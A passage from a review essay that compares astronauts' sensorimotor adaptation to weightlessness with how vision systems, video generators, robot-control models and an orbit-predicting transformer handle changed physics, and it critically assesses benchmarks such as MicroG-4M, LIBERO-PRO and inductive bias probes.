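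Robin Baurès and colleagues objected that the equipment could have produced the plateau. The ball on the screen moved at constant speed, but the ball behind it was real and fell under real gravity. In the slowest condition, the projected ball appeared to leave 214 milliseconds for a successful punch, while the real ball left only 24. Zago and colleagues replied that this mismatch nearly disappeared at the highest speed, 4.5 metres per second, and volunteers still punched too early. Baurès and colleagues also argued that people adapt their movements to the speed they see, but Zago and colleagues answered that hand speed stayed the same across the different starting speeds. Jörges and López-Moliner conclude that the mismatch may explain part of the plateau but not all the evidence for an internal model, which seems right. The objection doesn't apply to the Neurolab experiment, which used a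 single real ball.

The Neurolab astronauts lived in weightlessness but did not practise the catching task between test days. Over two weeks their catching movements became smoother, but they still started too early and did not regain the pattern seen on Earth. *Mental imagery of object motion in weightlessness* (Gravano, Lacquaniti and Zago, 2021) also describes some adaptation towards the end of the mission. This adaptation was slower than the volunteers' improvement in the laboratory, but the volunteers had explicit training and many similar trials in a row.

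### Which way is down?

Predicting how an object falls requires knowing gravity's direction as well as its strength. An aircraft flying along an arc can produce weightlessness for about 20 seconds at a time. *When up is down in 0g*, by Senot, Zago and colleagues, used such flights to test people's timing with virtual balls that approached from above or below. On the ground, people respond a little earlier to a ball from above, however it actually moves, as if they expect it to speed up as it descends. In weightlessness this bias reversed, and people behaved as though balls from above would slow down and balls from below would speed up.

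This result differs from Neurolab's, where the bias stayed the same as on Earth, probably because of what happens just before the weightless phase. The aircraft first pulls up, and for about 20 seconds everyone on board weighs 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as usual. The otoliths, small organs in the inner ear that respond to gravity and acceleration, then suddenly lose this load, and their signal resembles that of gravity pulling upwards. Senot and colleagues found evidence of a corresponding change in the otoliths' responses. Astronauts who have been in orbit for days have not just gone through this sudden change, and the cabin gives them a visible floor and ceiling, so they still treat a ball coming from the ceiling as falling.

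The two experiments are therefore both labelled 0g but test different things. They also make the internal model look more flexible than the training studies suggest, because people seem to combine a fairly fixed strength of gravity with a direction they infer from whatever cues they have. Lacquaniti and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers judged how long a target had been moving, with the scene and their own posture tilted in various ways. Pictures of the surroundings accounted for 43% of the effect of direction on the volunteers' precision, their own posture for 37%, and the target's direction relative to the true vertical for 20%.

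In an earlier laboratory experiment by Senot's group, people succeeded most often with balls that moved at constant speed, which would be surprising if they relied on a model of falling. Jörges and López-Moliner attribute this to the accelerating balls' higher final speed, which made them harder to hit. As on Neurolab, the evidence that people expected gravity came from the timing of their responses rather than their success rate.

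### Imagining a weightless ball

Gravano and colleagues asked astronauts to throw an imaginary tennis ball at the ceiling and catch it on the rebound. Before each trial, they told the astronauts how hard to throw and whether to imagine Earth's gravity or weightlessness. The astronauts had ten seconds to picture the action and ten to carry it out. The researchers measured the hand's speed, V, and the time between throw and catch, T.

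For a real ball in weightlessness, ignoring air resistance and assuming a perfect bounce,

T = K/V,

where K is the length of the whole path, up and back. Under gravity,

T = (2/g)(V − √(V² − gK)),

and a ball thrown more slowly than √(gK) falls back before it gets to the ceiling. With a path of 2.4 metres, the average for some real throws that the researchers recorded, that minimum is 4.9 metres per second. Fast throws hardly distinguish the two conditions. At 6 metres per second, the ball returns after 0.40 seconds in weightlessness and 0.50 on Earth. But a gentle throw at 1 metre per second brings the ball back after 2.4 seconds in orbit, and on Earth it never reaches the ceiling.

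When they imagined weightlessness, the astronauts threw more slowly and waited longer before closing the hand. They already did this on the ground before the flight, and they adapted further in space. One astronaut instead threw the imaginary ball at a wall. A real ball thrown this way would follow a curve under gravity and a straight line without it, and the astronaut's arm movements also differed between the two imagined conditions.

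People who know about weightlessness can act out some of its consequences on request, although the same kind of knowledge did not correct their timing in a real catch. Gravano and colleagues suggest that imagery may avoid this timing error because it engages partly different brain regions from those that control movements towards real objects. The evidence that the astronauts were running a mental simulation is fairly weak. A rule such as "throw gently and wait" would produce the same broad pattern, and half of the twelve astronauts had been to space before the study, so weightlessness was not new to them. The experiment does show that explicitly announcing the change can help when the test-taker has time to think and no moving object triggers a habitual response.

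### The strong-prior account

Jörges and López-Moliner explain the catching results with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a state of the world after one has seen some data:

P(world | data) ∝ P(data | world) × P(world).

The last term is the prior, which summarises earlier experience. If both the prior and the sensory evidence follow bell curves, the best estimate of gravity is a weighted average,

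ĝ = w × 9.81 + (1 − w) × s,

where s is the value that the senses suggest and w is larger when the prior is more precise. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and the sensory evidence one of 3. Then w is 0.9, and even when the evidence points to zero gravity, the estimate is 8.8 m/s². Jörges and López-Moliner call gravity a strong prior because a lifetime on Earth has made it so precise that it overrides evidence to the contrary. Gaveau, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Gravitational influence on human cognition and behavior*, still describe gravity as a prior for predicting how bodies and objects move.

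The account explains why astronauts keep catching too early and why two weeks in orbit change so little. It is also consistent with a study in which seven-month-old infants, but not five-month-olds, expected dropped objects to speed up. The prior could plausibly come from experience, though other studies suggest that newborns are already somewhat sensitive to how gravity affects the way animals move. It is less clear how people account for air resistance, which makes real objects accelerate a little more slowly than 9.81 m/s² as they fall. The prior might be slightly below 1g, or people might have a separate expectation about air resistance that is easier to adjust.

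The strong-prior account can fit any amount of incomplete adaptation, since w could be anything between zero and one. Its one risky prediction is that people in orbit will never act as though objects have negative weight, because a weighted average of 9.81 and zero can't be negative.

### Gripping an object that weighs nothing

Grip force is how hard the fingers squeeze an object, and load force is the force that would pull the object out of the fingers. When people swing an object up and down, they increase their grip force almost exactly in step with the load force. This happens too quickly to be a reaction, so grip force can be used to track the load they predict from moment to moment.

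Objects usually put less load on the hand in weightlessness, so a lighter grip would do. Yet people who experience 0g for the first time on an aircraft squeeze harder than they do on the ground, then relax with practice, as Gravano and colleagues note. Opsomer, Théate and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation During Rhythmic Arm Movements in Mars, Moon, and Micro-Gravity*, interpret the extra force as a safety margin against uncertain predictions. People still time their grip to the load from the start. In inversion-chair experiments reported in Opsomer's doctoral thesis, *Short- and long-term adaptation of grip dynamics and arm kinematics* (2021), most volunteers also matched their grip to the load from their first upside-down movements, although those movements used different muscles. Their arm movements took much longer to adjust, and those adjustments carried over when they were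 upright again. Grip control therefore seems to use a model in which people can quickly reset at least the direction of gravity, much as one can change g in the law of free fall but not in a rule fitted to Earth.

The thesis also contains interim results from six astronauts on the International Space Station. They held an instrumented object between thumb and forefinger and swung it through 40 centimetres in time to a metronome. A 400-gram object swung smoothly once a second has a peak acceleration of 7.9 m/s². On Earth, its weight raises the load to about 7.1 newtons at the bottom of the swing and lowers it to about 0.8 at the top. In orbit, the load is 3.2 newtons at both ends. An astronaut who still expected the object to have weight should therefore grip harder at the bottom. One who had adapted completely should grip equally hard at both ends, and one who expected the object to float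 upwards should grip harder at the top.

The six astronauts gripped harder relative to the load at the top of the swing, but at the bottom the ratio of grip to load was about the same as on Earth. Opsomer found that part of the difference had a mechanical cause. At the top, the load fell more on the index finger than on the thumb, so that finger needed a firmer grip. Once Opsomer allowed for this and for friction, the remaining difference in safety margin was not statistically significant.

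In May 2026, Opsomer, Vandergooten and colleagues published a study of eleven astronauts, *Effect of Risks, Consequences, and Gravitational Priors on Sensorimotor Coordination*. They found that experience of Earth's gravity still affects how people handle objects after months in orbit, and that people overcompensate for the missing weight. They interpret this as "an anti-Bayesian anticipation of object buoyancy or negative weight". It is anti-Bayesian because the implied estimate of gravity is below zero, whereas a weighted average of zero and Earth's 9.81 m/s² would lie between the two.

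Many news reports reversed the result. Farrant (2026), in *Astronauts' brains retain memory of gravity even after months in space*, wrote that the brain still behaves as if gravity were present, and ScienceAlert's *Space does something strange to astronauts' sense of gravity* described astronauts as anticipating a fight against gravity. According to Scientific American's *Astronauts’ brains don’t fully adapt to moving in microgravity, new study finds*, their brains predicted that the object would feel as heavy as on Earth. These accounts describe leftover weight, which predicts the opposite errors from negative weight. The confusion is understandable, since the study's senior author, Philippe Lefèvre, told Scientific American that after decades of gravity "we cannot forget it". Nautilus' *The Ghost of Microgravity in Astronauts’ Brains* (2026) comes closer, describing astronauts as clamping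 down on an object that they moved upwards, as if it might fly away.

If the negative-weight interpretation is right, the strong-prior account can't fully explain grip. It could still explain catching, where the errors lean towards 1g. People may overcorrect for weightlessness in one kind of movement and barely correct for it in another. The mechanical explanation and the sample of eleven are both reasons for caution.

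Lionel Bringoux, who studies gravity and movement but was not involved in the study, prefers a simpler explanation, that astronauts keep a larger safety margin than they need and stop adapting once their grip is good enough. The 2026 study partly supports this. Opsomer and colleagues found that grip in orbit depended on the object's kinetic energy as well as on the load. In a regular swing, the object moves fastest at the midpoint, where the load in orbit passes through zero. Someone who considered only the risk of slipping would barely need to hold on there. Astronauts evidently also consider how much harm a loose object could do. This could explain a firm grip throughout the swing, but not why they would grip harder at one end, because kinetic energy is the same whether the object is going up or down.

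Returning to Earth changed the task again and showed that the astronauts had learned something in orbit. In their first movements with the object, they seemed to mispredict the load, and some said it felt heavier than they expected. They adjusted gradually over those movements, and Scientific American reports that both grip and rhythm recovered quickly. Space.com's *Astronauts face grip strength challenge in space and on Earth, scientists find* reports that astronauts struggled to grip properly months after landing, which doesn't match the published account of brief adjustments shortly after return.

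Some errors in orbit may come from misjudging mass rather than from expecting Earth's gravity. Astronauts on the China Space Station took longer to reach for a target than they had before the flight. Hedrih (2026), in *New space station study reveals a hidden side effect of long-term microgravity*, reports that they began with too little force and made up for it later, as if they underestimated the mass of their arms. In *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight*, the researchers attribute this to losing most of the feeling of an arm's weight, which people on Earth use to help judge its mass. In typical laboratory tests of adaptation, such as those that shift the image of the hand on a screen, the new conditions are consistent, so people can learn them. Weightlessness changes the physics and also removes some of the information people need to learn the new physics. An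 astronaut with a good model of how force, mass and acceleration are related could still use too little force by underestimating the mass of the arm.

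## Do vision systems, video models and robots cope when the physics or the scene changes?

Astronauts in orbit start their catches too early because they still expect gravity. Vision systems trained on footage of people on Earth may also have learned to expect its effects, for instance that someone with bent legs is sitting on something. *Go Beyond Earth* (Wen, Qi et al., 2025) introduces MicroG-4M, a benchmark that tests for this with 4,759 three-second clips of people in weightlessness. About 3,400 show real crews, mostly inside spacecraft, and the rest come from films that the researchers considered physically realistic. Annotators marked which of 50 actions each person was performing. The benchmark also uses 1,238 of the clips to test whether a system can caption the scene and answer questions about it.

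### Recognising what a floating person is doing

The main score for recognising actions is mean average precision. For each action, the system ranks all the people in the test clips by how likely they are to be doing it, and it scores higher when the people who are doing it come near the top. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all the actions.

Slow, an established video recogniser, scored 16.2% on the microgravity clips when trained only on Earth footage. The same design scored 45.2% when Wen and colleagues trained it on MicroG-4M, and none of the twelve systems they trained this way scored above 47.1%.

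Recognisers usually do worse on any unfamiliar collection of videos, so the low first score could have had little to do with gravity. Wen and colleagues also tested the Earth-trained systems on JHMDB, another set of action clips filmed on Earth. Slow scored 34.2% there, and a related system, SlowFast, scored 47.5%, compared with 23.8% on the microgravity clips. They conclude that the extra loss in orbit comes from the physics.

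The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Spacecraft cabins are cramped and full of equipment, crews wear unusual clothing, the camera can be at any angle, and the clips have a resolution of 480p or less. Any of these could reduce a recogniser's accuracy. The actors in the film clips were mostly pretending to be weightless, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that using film footage introduces bias.

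The choice of score also exaggerates the gap. An imperfect ranking gets a lower average precision when the action is rarer, and 36 of the 50 actions in MicroG-4M have fewer than 100 annotations. Wen and colleagues also report the chance that the system ranks a random person doing the action above a random person who isn't, a measure that doesn't depend on rarity. On this measure, where guessing gets 50%, Slow fell only from 77.0% on JHMDB to 73.8% on MicroG-4M, and SlowFast from 84.0% to 77.8%.

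The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that microgravity caused them. In the examples Wen and colleagues show, the Earth-trained system labelled floating astronauts as sitting or bending but still recognised people holding objects. Unusual clothing or poor lighting should have affected recognition of both posture and holding. Retraining helped with posture, as expected if microgravity was the cause, but it also helped with hugging and working on a computer, where microgravity is a less obvious explanation.

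Some of the improvement may come from learning the annotators' conventions. The annotators label many free-floating astronauts as standing, and the real footage contains 2,520 annotations of standing and only 13 of sitting. A system can learn to label people in space stations as standing without learning anything about weightlessness. Wen and colleagues also appear to have divided the data by clip rather than by recording, so the same astronaut in the same module could appear in both training and testing.

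A better control would be footage of the same people doing the same actions in a replica of the cabin on the ground, filmed with the same cameras. Rotating ordinary footage by 90 or 180 degrees would show how much of the drop in performance comes from orientation alone. Wen and colleagues removed scenes filmed on the ground, such as launch preparations, some of which might have been useful for these comparisons.

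Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, did surprisingly well without any training on MicroG-4M. Its F1 score, which combines the share of actions it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 25.4%, compared with 26.1% for the retrained Slow model. However, many of the clips come from public YouTube videos, so Gemini may have trained on similar or even the same footage.

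### Video generators that copied the nearest case

A video generator has to produce what happens next, which requires more physics than labelling what is already visible. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether such systems can learn physical laws from video alone in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained generators from scratch on simple simulated scenes, such as a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a thrown ball falling. In these scenes, the generator received the first three frames, enough to show how fast each ball was moving, and produced the rest.

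A ball moving at constant speed should keep going at that speed. Within the trained range of speeds and sizes, a large video generator's average error in speed was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring a perfect video. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized generator had errors of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.36 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

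To find out what the generators were doing instead, Kang and colleagues trained one on videos of balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4, then showed it slower balls. It tended to speed them up towards the speeds in its training videos. When those videos also included mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Kang and colleagues conclude that the generator imitates the closest training example. But a ball moving right at a speed of 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so "closest" can't refer to velocity alone.

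Another experiment by Kang and colleagues helps show which properties make a training example count as close to a new scene. They trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. Right after the given frames, the ball turned into a square. A red square likewise turned into a ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. They compared other pairs of properties in the same way and found that the generators matched examples by colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last.

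The generators did better when a new case lay between familiar ones. They handled unseen speeds if the gap in the training range was narrow, and unseen collisions if the training data surrounded them. When the number of object combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos for new combinations of familiar objects fell from 67% to 10%. A lookup table with interpolation behaves the same way, like the table of falling times that works at 1.5 metres but fails at 8 metres.

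### Can current video models do better?

The generators of 2024 were small and were trained only on coloured shapes. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 current video models, some of them designed for robotics or physical simulation. They used pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, for example, a box sticks out over the edge of a desk, just far enough to fall in one picture and not quite far enough in the other. The model generates a video from each picture, and it solves the pair only if both videos show the right outcome.

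Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% on average across real and simulated scenes, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. A model can score below chance without having the physics backwards because, as with the Winograd twins, it never solves a pair if it gives both pictures the same outcome. Unclear videos also count as wrong.

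A model could solve some pairs by reacting to any visible change, so Luo and colleagues also moved objects by steps of the same size that should not affect the outcome. The video models changed the outcome about as often for these steps as for the ones that should change it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer for 61% of the steps that should change the outcome and only 15% of the others.

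Kang and colleagues had suggested that a picture may not contain enough detail to settle such close cases, but Luo and colleagues' results make this explanation unlikely here. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the pictures placed the tipping point close to its true position. Giving its measurements to a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so the physics was easy once the agent had measured the scene. When Luo and colleagues told the best video model which outcome to show, it solved 73.7% of pairs, so it can usually draw the right outcome but can't work out from the picture which outcome will follow.

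These tests change the arrangement of objects but not the laws of physics. Testing altered gravity is harder because video models don't reliably reproduce Earth's gravity. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that balls fell too slowly in every model it examined. A model with this fault might seem to pass a test of lunar gravity by accident. The tester therefore has to request at least two strengths of gravity and compare the results.

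The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes an emerging standard method that includes changing one physical parameter and checking that the right things change while everything else stays the same. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also isolates one concept or constant at a time, such as friction or the thickness of a fluid. None of the models it tested was consistent enough to simulate real interactions reliably.

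*PhysEditWorld* (2026) tested whether a version of the video model Wan2.2 could follow requests for a quarter, three quarters and ten times normal gravity. In one matched set of scenes, the model produced almost no acceleration at any of the three levels, and it scored 33.3% for putting them in the right order. After the model was fine-tuned on the project's own data, acceleration rose with the requested gravity and the score was 100%. This single example suggests that the untuned model largely ignored the requested gravity, and that suitable training can make the model respond to it.

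*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* trained a small add-on to correct the speed of falling balls. The add-on also helped with two balls dropped together and with slopes of 30 to 75 degrees, though it wasn't trained on either. It may have corrected something like gravity, or it may have just sped up all motion, which would also help in these cases. Testing it on a ball rolling across a level floor would distinguish the two explanations, because correcting gravity shouldn't change that ball's speed.

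### Robots that reach for where the object used to be

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The training data contains 50 human demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout, and the standard test repeats the same tasks with only tiny shifts in the objects' positions.

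Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, retested robot-control models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard LIBERO benchmark. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". This is weaker evidence than the reach for a missing bottle, since a meaningless instruction has no right response and the usual task is a reasonable guess.

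LIBERO-PRO changes one thing at a time. The table shows success rates averaged over its four groups of tasks, using figures that Singh and Kanjilal (2026) collected in *RageVLA*. OpenVLA and π0.5 are widely used models trained on the original demonstrations, and RageVLA is Singh and Kanjilal's own model.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 90% | above 90% | 96% |
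| Appearance of objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Objects swap places | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Different task | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The high scores on tests that change appearance or wording are weak evidence of understanding, because a robot that replays a memorised movement still succeeds. Averages can also hide complete failure in one group of tasks. In new surroundings, OpenVLA succeeded at least 85% of the time in three groups of tasks and never in the fourth.

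The scores of 0% and 1% for a different task may be unfair. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name that doesn't change when the task does. Unless the tester corrects this, the robot receives the old instruction and is marked as failing because it didn't carry out the new one. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which instructions the published scores used. They cite an independent rerun in which π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time with the old instructions and 26% with the right ones. The model is therefore still poor at new tasks, but some of its apparent failures probably occurred because it was given the wrong instructions.

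In Singh and Kanjilal's tests, π0.5 succeeded less often the farther the object was moved. It succeeded every time in the original layout, in about 91% of attempts when the object moved 7 centimetres, 60% at 14, between 7 and 11% at 28, and never at 35. Half of the attempts at 35 centimetres were impossible for any robot, because the object was out of reach, the basket was off the table or the file wouldn't load, but π0.5 also failed all the others.

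Other changes do less damage. *LIBERO-Plus*, a similar benchmark, also varies the camera, the lighting and the noise in the images. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that noise lowered the scores of two leading models by 14.8 and 20.4 percentage points, a serious drop but far from a collapse.

RageVLA differs from the older models in both its training data and its inputs, and Singh and Kanjilal didn't measure how much each contributes to its scores. They automatically rearranged the demonstrations to make about 130,000 new ones, with objects in random positions, on different surfaces and in different rooms. They also gave the model an explicit list of objects and their locations. They took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but random placement can produce swapped layouts, so these are no longer very unusual for RageVLA. They didn't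 vary colours or textures, and RageVLA does worse than the older models when appearance changes. This suggests that variety in training accounts for at least some of its robustness.

Another test gave RageVLA false locations while leaving the camera images correct. In the original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. False locations would not have affected a robot replaying memorised movements, so the drop is good evidence that RageVLA acts on the locations it receives. When the list of locations was removed, RageVLA still succeeded 96.5% of the time in the original layouts but only 69% in swapped ones. It can evidently use other information instead, though this works best in familiar scenes.

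A language model can also write a program for the robot, with separate steps for finding an object and planning the grasp. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports that such programs beat the best alternative by 41.5 to 77 percentage points on LIBERO-PRO tests that change the position or the task. *RoboAuto* (2026) reports average success of 87.4%, compared with 65.6% for ASPIRE, across 83 test settings, most of them from LIBERO-PRO. A program that looks up an object's position before moving should work wherever the object is, for the same reason that the agent with measurements did well on the falling box.

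But the comparison with π0.5 is uneven because only ASPIRE practiced on the changes before the test. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), ASPIRE wrote a separate program for every task under every change, 60 in all, and debugged each on 15 examples of that change.

### A flying robot that trained for weightlessness

On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation to fly a robot aboard the International Space Station. The robot, NASA's Astrobee, is a cube about 30 centimetres wide that moves by blowing air with electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* that it attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including leaving its dock, turning and moving in a straight line. One attempt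 to dock failed, possibly because the robot had misjudged its position, and NASA's standard controller took over until a second attempt succeeded. The network was less accurate than the standard controller but stayed within the permitted error in the manoeuvres it completed.

The network trained entirely in simulated 0g. Although its result looks better than the astronauts' early catches, the flight tested whether the simulation was realistic enough, not whether the network could cope with a change in gravity. A fairer comparison with the astronauts would be a drone that had learned to hover on Earth. If it kept pushing upwards in weightlessness with a force equal to its weight on Earth, it would accelerate towards the ceiling and cover the first metre in 0.45 seconds.

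Success after training on a new condition shows only that a system can learn that condition, just as a table of falling times can be remeasured on the Moon. That is enough for an engineer who needs a working robot on the station and can train it for 0g. But to show that the system has a causal model that includes gravity, it needs to succeed without such training. The improvement on MicroG-4M after retraining and ASPIRE's success after practice don't provide evidence of such a model, however large they are.

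Training in the right conditions doesn't guarantee success either. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained one network on the full range of manoeuvres from the start, and it reached the goal in fewer than 10% of simulated tests. The network they flew started with an easy manoeuvre and progressed through 22 levels of difficulty in training, and it reached the goal in 92%.

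Stewart and colleagues also tested a real change, to the robot's mass. Astrobee weighs about 9 kilograms on the ground, and during training the simulated robot's mass varied by at most 1.5 kilograms either way. When they let it vary well beyond that range, from almost nothing to double the normal value, the network still succeeded in 89% of simulated tests. It copes because it keeps correcting whatever error remains. It can't have been using a model of how mass affects motion to adjust its pushes, because it has no memory and its only inputs are the robot's current velocities and its distance and rotation from the goal, none of which indicates how heavy the robot is. NASA's standard controller corrects errors in a similar way, and in a simulated undocking it was also fairly robust to a change in mass.

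## Can a model predict planetary orbits without having the law of gravity?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately without a law of gravity. He had found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Decades later, Isaac Newton's law of gravity gave the same orbits but also applied to cannonballs and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They concluded that it hadn't. In February 2026 two groups replied, one blaming the way Vafa's team had trained the network and the other the way the team had tested it.

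### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, and the network had to predict the next position from the earlier ones, recorded every week or every six months. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so assuming that they stay where they are would already give an R² of about 0.998. But one step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that assumption's, and after 100 steps it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

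The researchers then changed the question from positions to forces. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, but only Newton's ideas carried over to new ones. By Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further, on the orbits of our own eight planets with the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They gave the same examples to an "oracle", a simple method that knew the true masses, relative positions and velocities and copied from the two most similar cases. The oracle predicted the forces well, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that described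 the situation in the right terms.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of outputs, on five random samples of its predictions. The search found a different formula each time, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)) or sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. The search recovered Newton's law every time when it was run on the oracle's predictions instead.

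Vafa and colleagues infer that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. But the samples came from the same network and the same pool of systems, and did not differ physically. When outputs follow no simple formula, the formula that fits best will depend on which points are in the sample. The result is therefore good evidence that the network's forces followed no simple law, but weak evidence that the network had a different law for each of the five samples.

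The oracle also had an advantage in this test because it knew each planet's mass. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star, so the network could rarely work out the mass from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including the true force at two points of every test orbit in the training examples. But the missing masses don't explain the failure on our own solar system, because there the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the search still gave a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

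A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt described a planet orbiting the sun without explaining that the numbers were forces, so even a model that knew Newton's law had to guess that it was relevant. Good results would not have shown much either. In the published example prompt, the force should change by only about 11% over the whole series, so a smooth curve through the known values would come close.

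### How the inductive bias probe works

The force tests are a special case of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some rules over others when several fit the data. The probe therefore gives the network very few examples and measures how it extrapolates from them.

Suppose a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting at the first. A network has learned to predict legal moves from lists of "left", "right" and "stay". The tester wants to know whether the network tracks the state, which here is the square the counter is on.

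1. The tester randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each square.
2. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 move lists, each labelled with the number of the square where it ends.
3. The copy then labels move lists that it has not seen.
4. The tester repeats this 100 times with new random numbers and a fresh copy, and compares the answers.

"Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end on the third square, so a network that tracks squares should give them the same label whatever the random numbers are. It should also treat lists that end on different squares differently. The two measures are

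R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states),

where R stands for respecting state and D for distinguishing it. The tester needs both, because a network that always answers 1 would get a perfect R-IB while distinguishing nothing. Two unrelated answers of 0 or 1 agree half the time by luck, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 0 uninformative and 1 perfect.

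Orbital states are continuous, so the labels were random linear functions of the masses, relative position and velocity. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

On the row of squares, networks did well with two or three squares but worse with five, where the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. The researchers also tested five types of network on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. The networks were trained on lists of moves, and their preferred next move was legal at least 99% of the time, but their R-IB was only 0.56 to 0.70 and their D-IB 0.61 to 0.80. The researchers chose openings that all contained the same ten moves in different orders, so a network couldn't score well by ignoring the order.

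They also found a likely reason. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. All five networks were also worse at telling two boards apart if the same moves were legal on both. For the transformer, the D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for the others. Predicting legal moves only requires the features of the board that affect them, so training on that task does little to make a network retain the others.

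The Othello scores are hard to interpret, though. A transformer with no training on Othello moves had almost the same R-IB as the trained one and a higher D-IB (0.84 compared with 0.62). But when both were then trained to judge which colour had more discs, the one trained on moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on moves had therefore taught the model something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

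Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores learn such tasks better, with unsigned correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 for accuracy. Their published scores for all ten trained and untrained networks give correlations of the same sizes, but negative, so the networks with better scores did worse. The correlations for the five trained networks alone are also negative, at about −0.6 to −0.7. The orbit results don't depend on this, but the probe's scores shouldn't be used to predict how well a network will learn a new task.

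### The first reply: seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin like a separate word. Before training, the network represents each bin by a random list of numbers, so bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

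Liu and colleagues examined the published network with linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to a network's frozen numbers. The probes recovered the coordinates from the bins' lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances, let alone a force that depends on distance. A formula they fitted to small experiments with a simple oscillation implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

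But the network predicted positions very accurately, so some part of it must have used the bins well. The probe covered only the lists at the network's input, and Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be stored in a form that a linear probe misses.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary coordinates did worse because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors grow until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to handle imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

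The improved network still resembled Kepler more than Newton. What it represented depended on how many past positions it could see, as the R² of the linear probes shows:

| Positions the network sees | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A short window favours Newton because two positions are enough to extend a straight line, and gravity supplies the rest. For a short time step Δt,

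next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + aΔt²,

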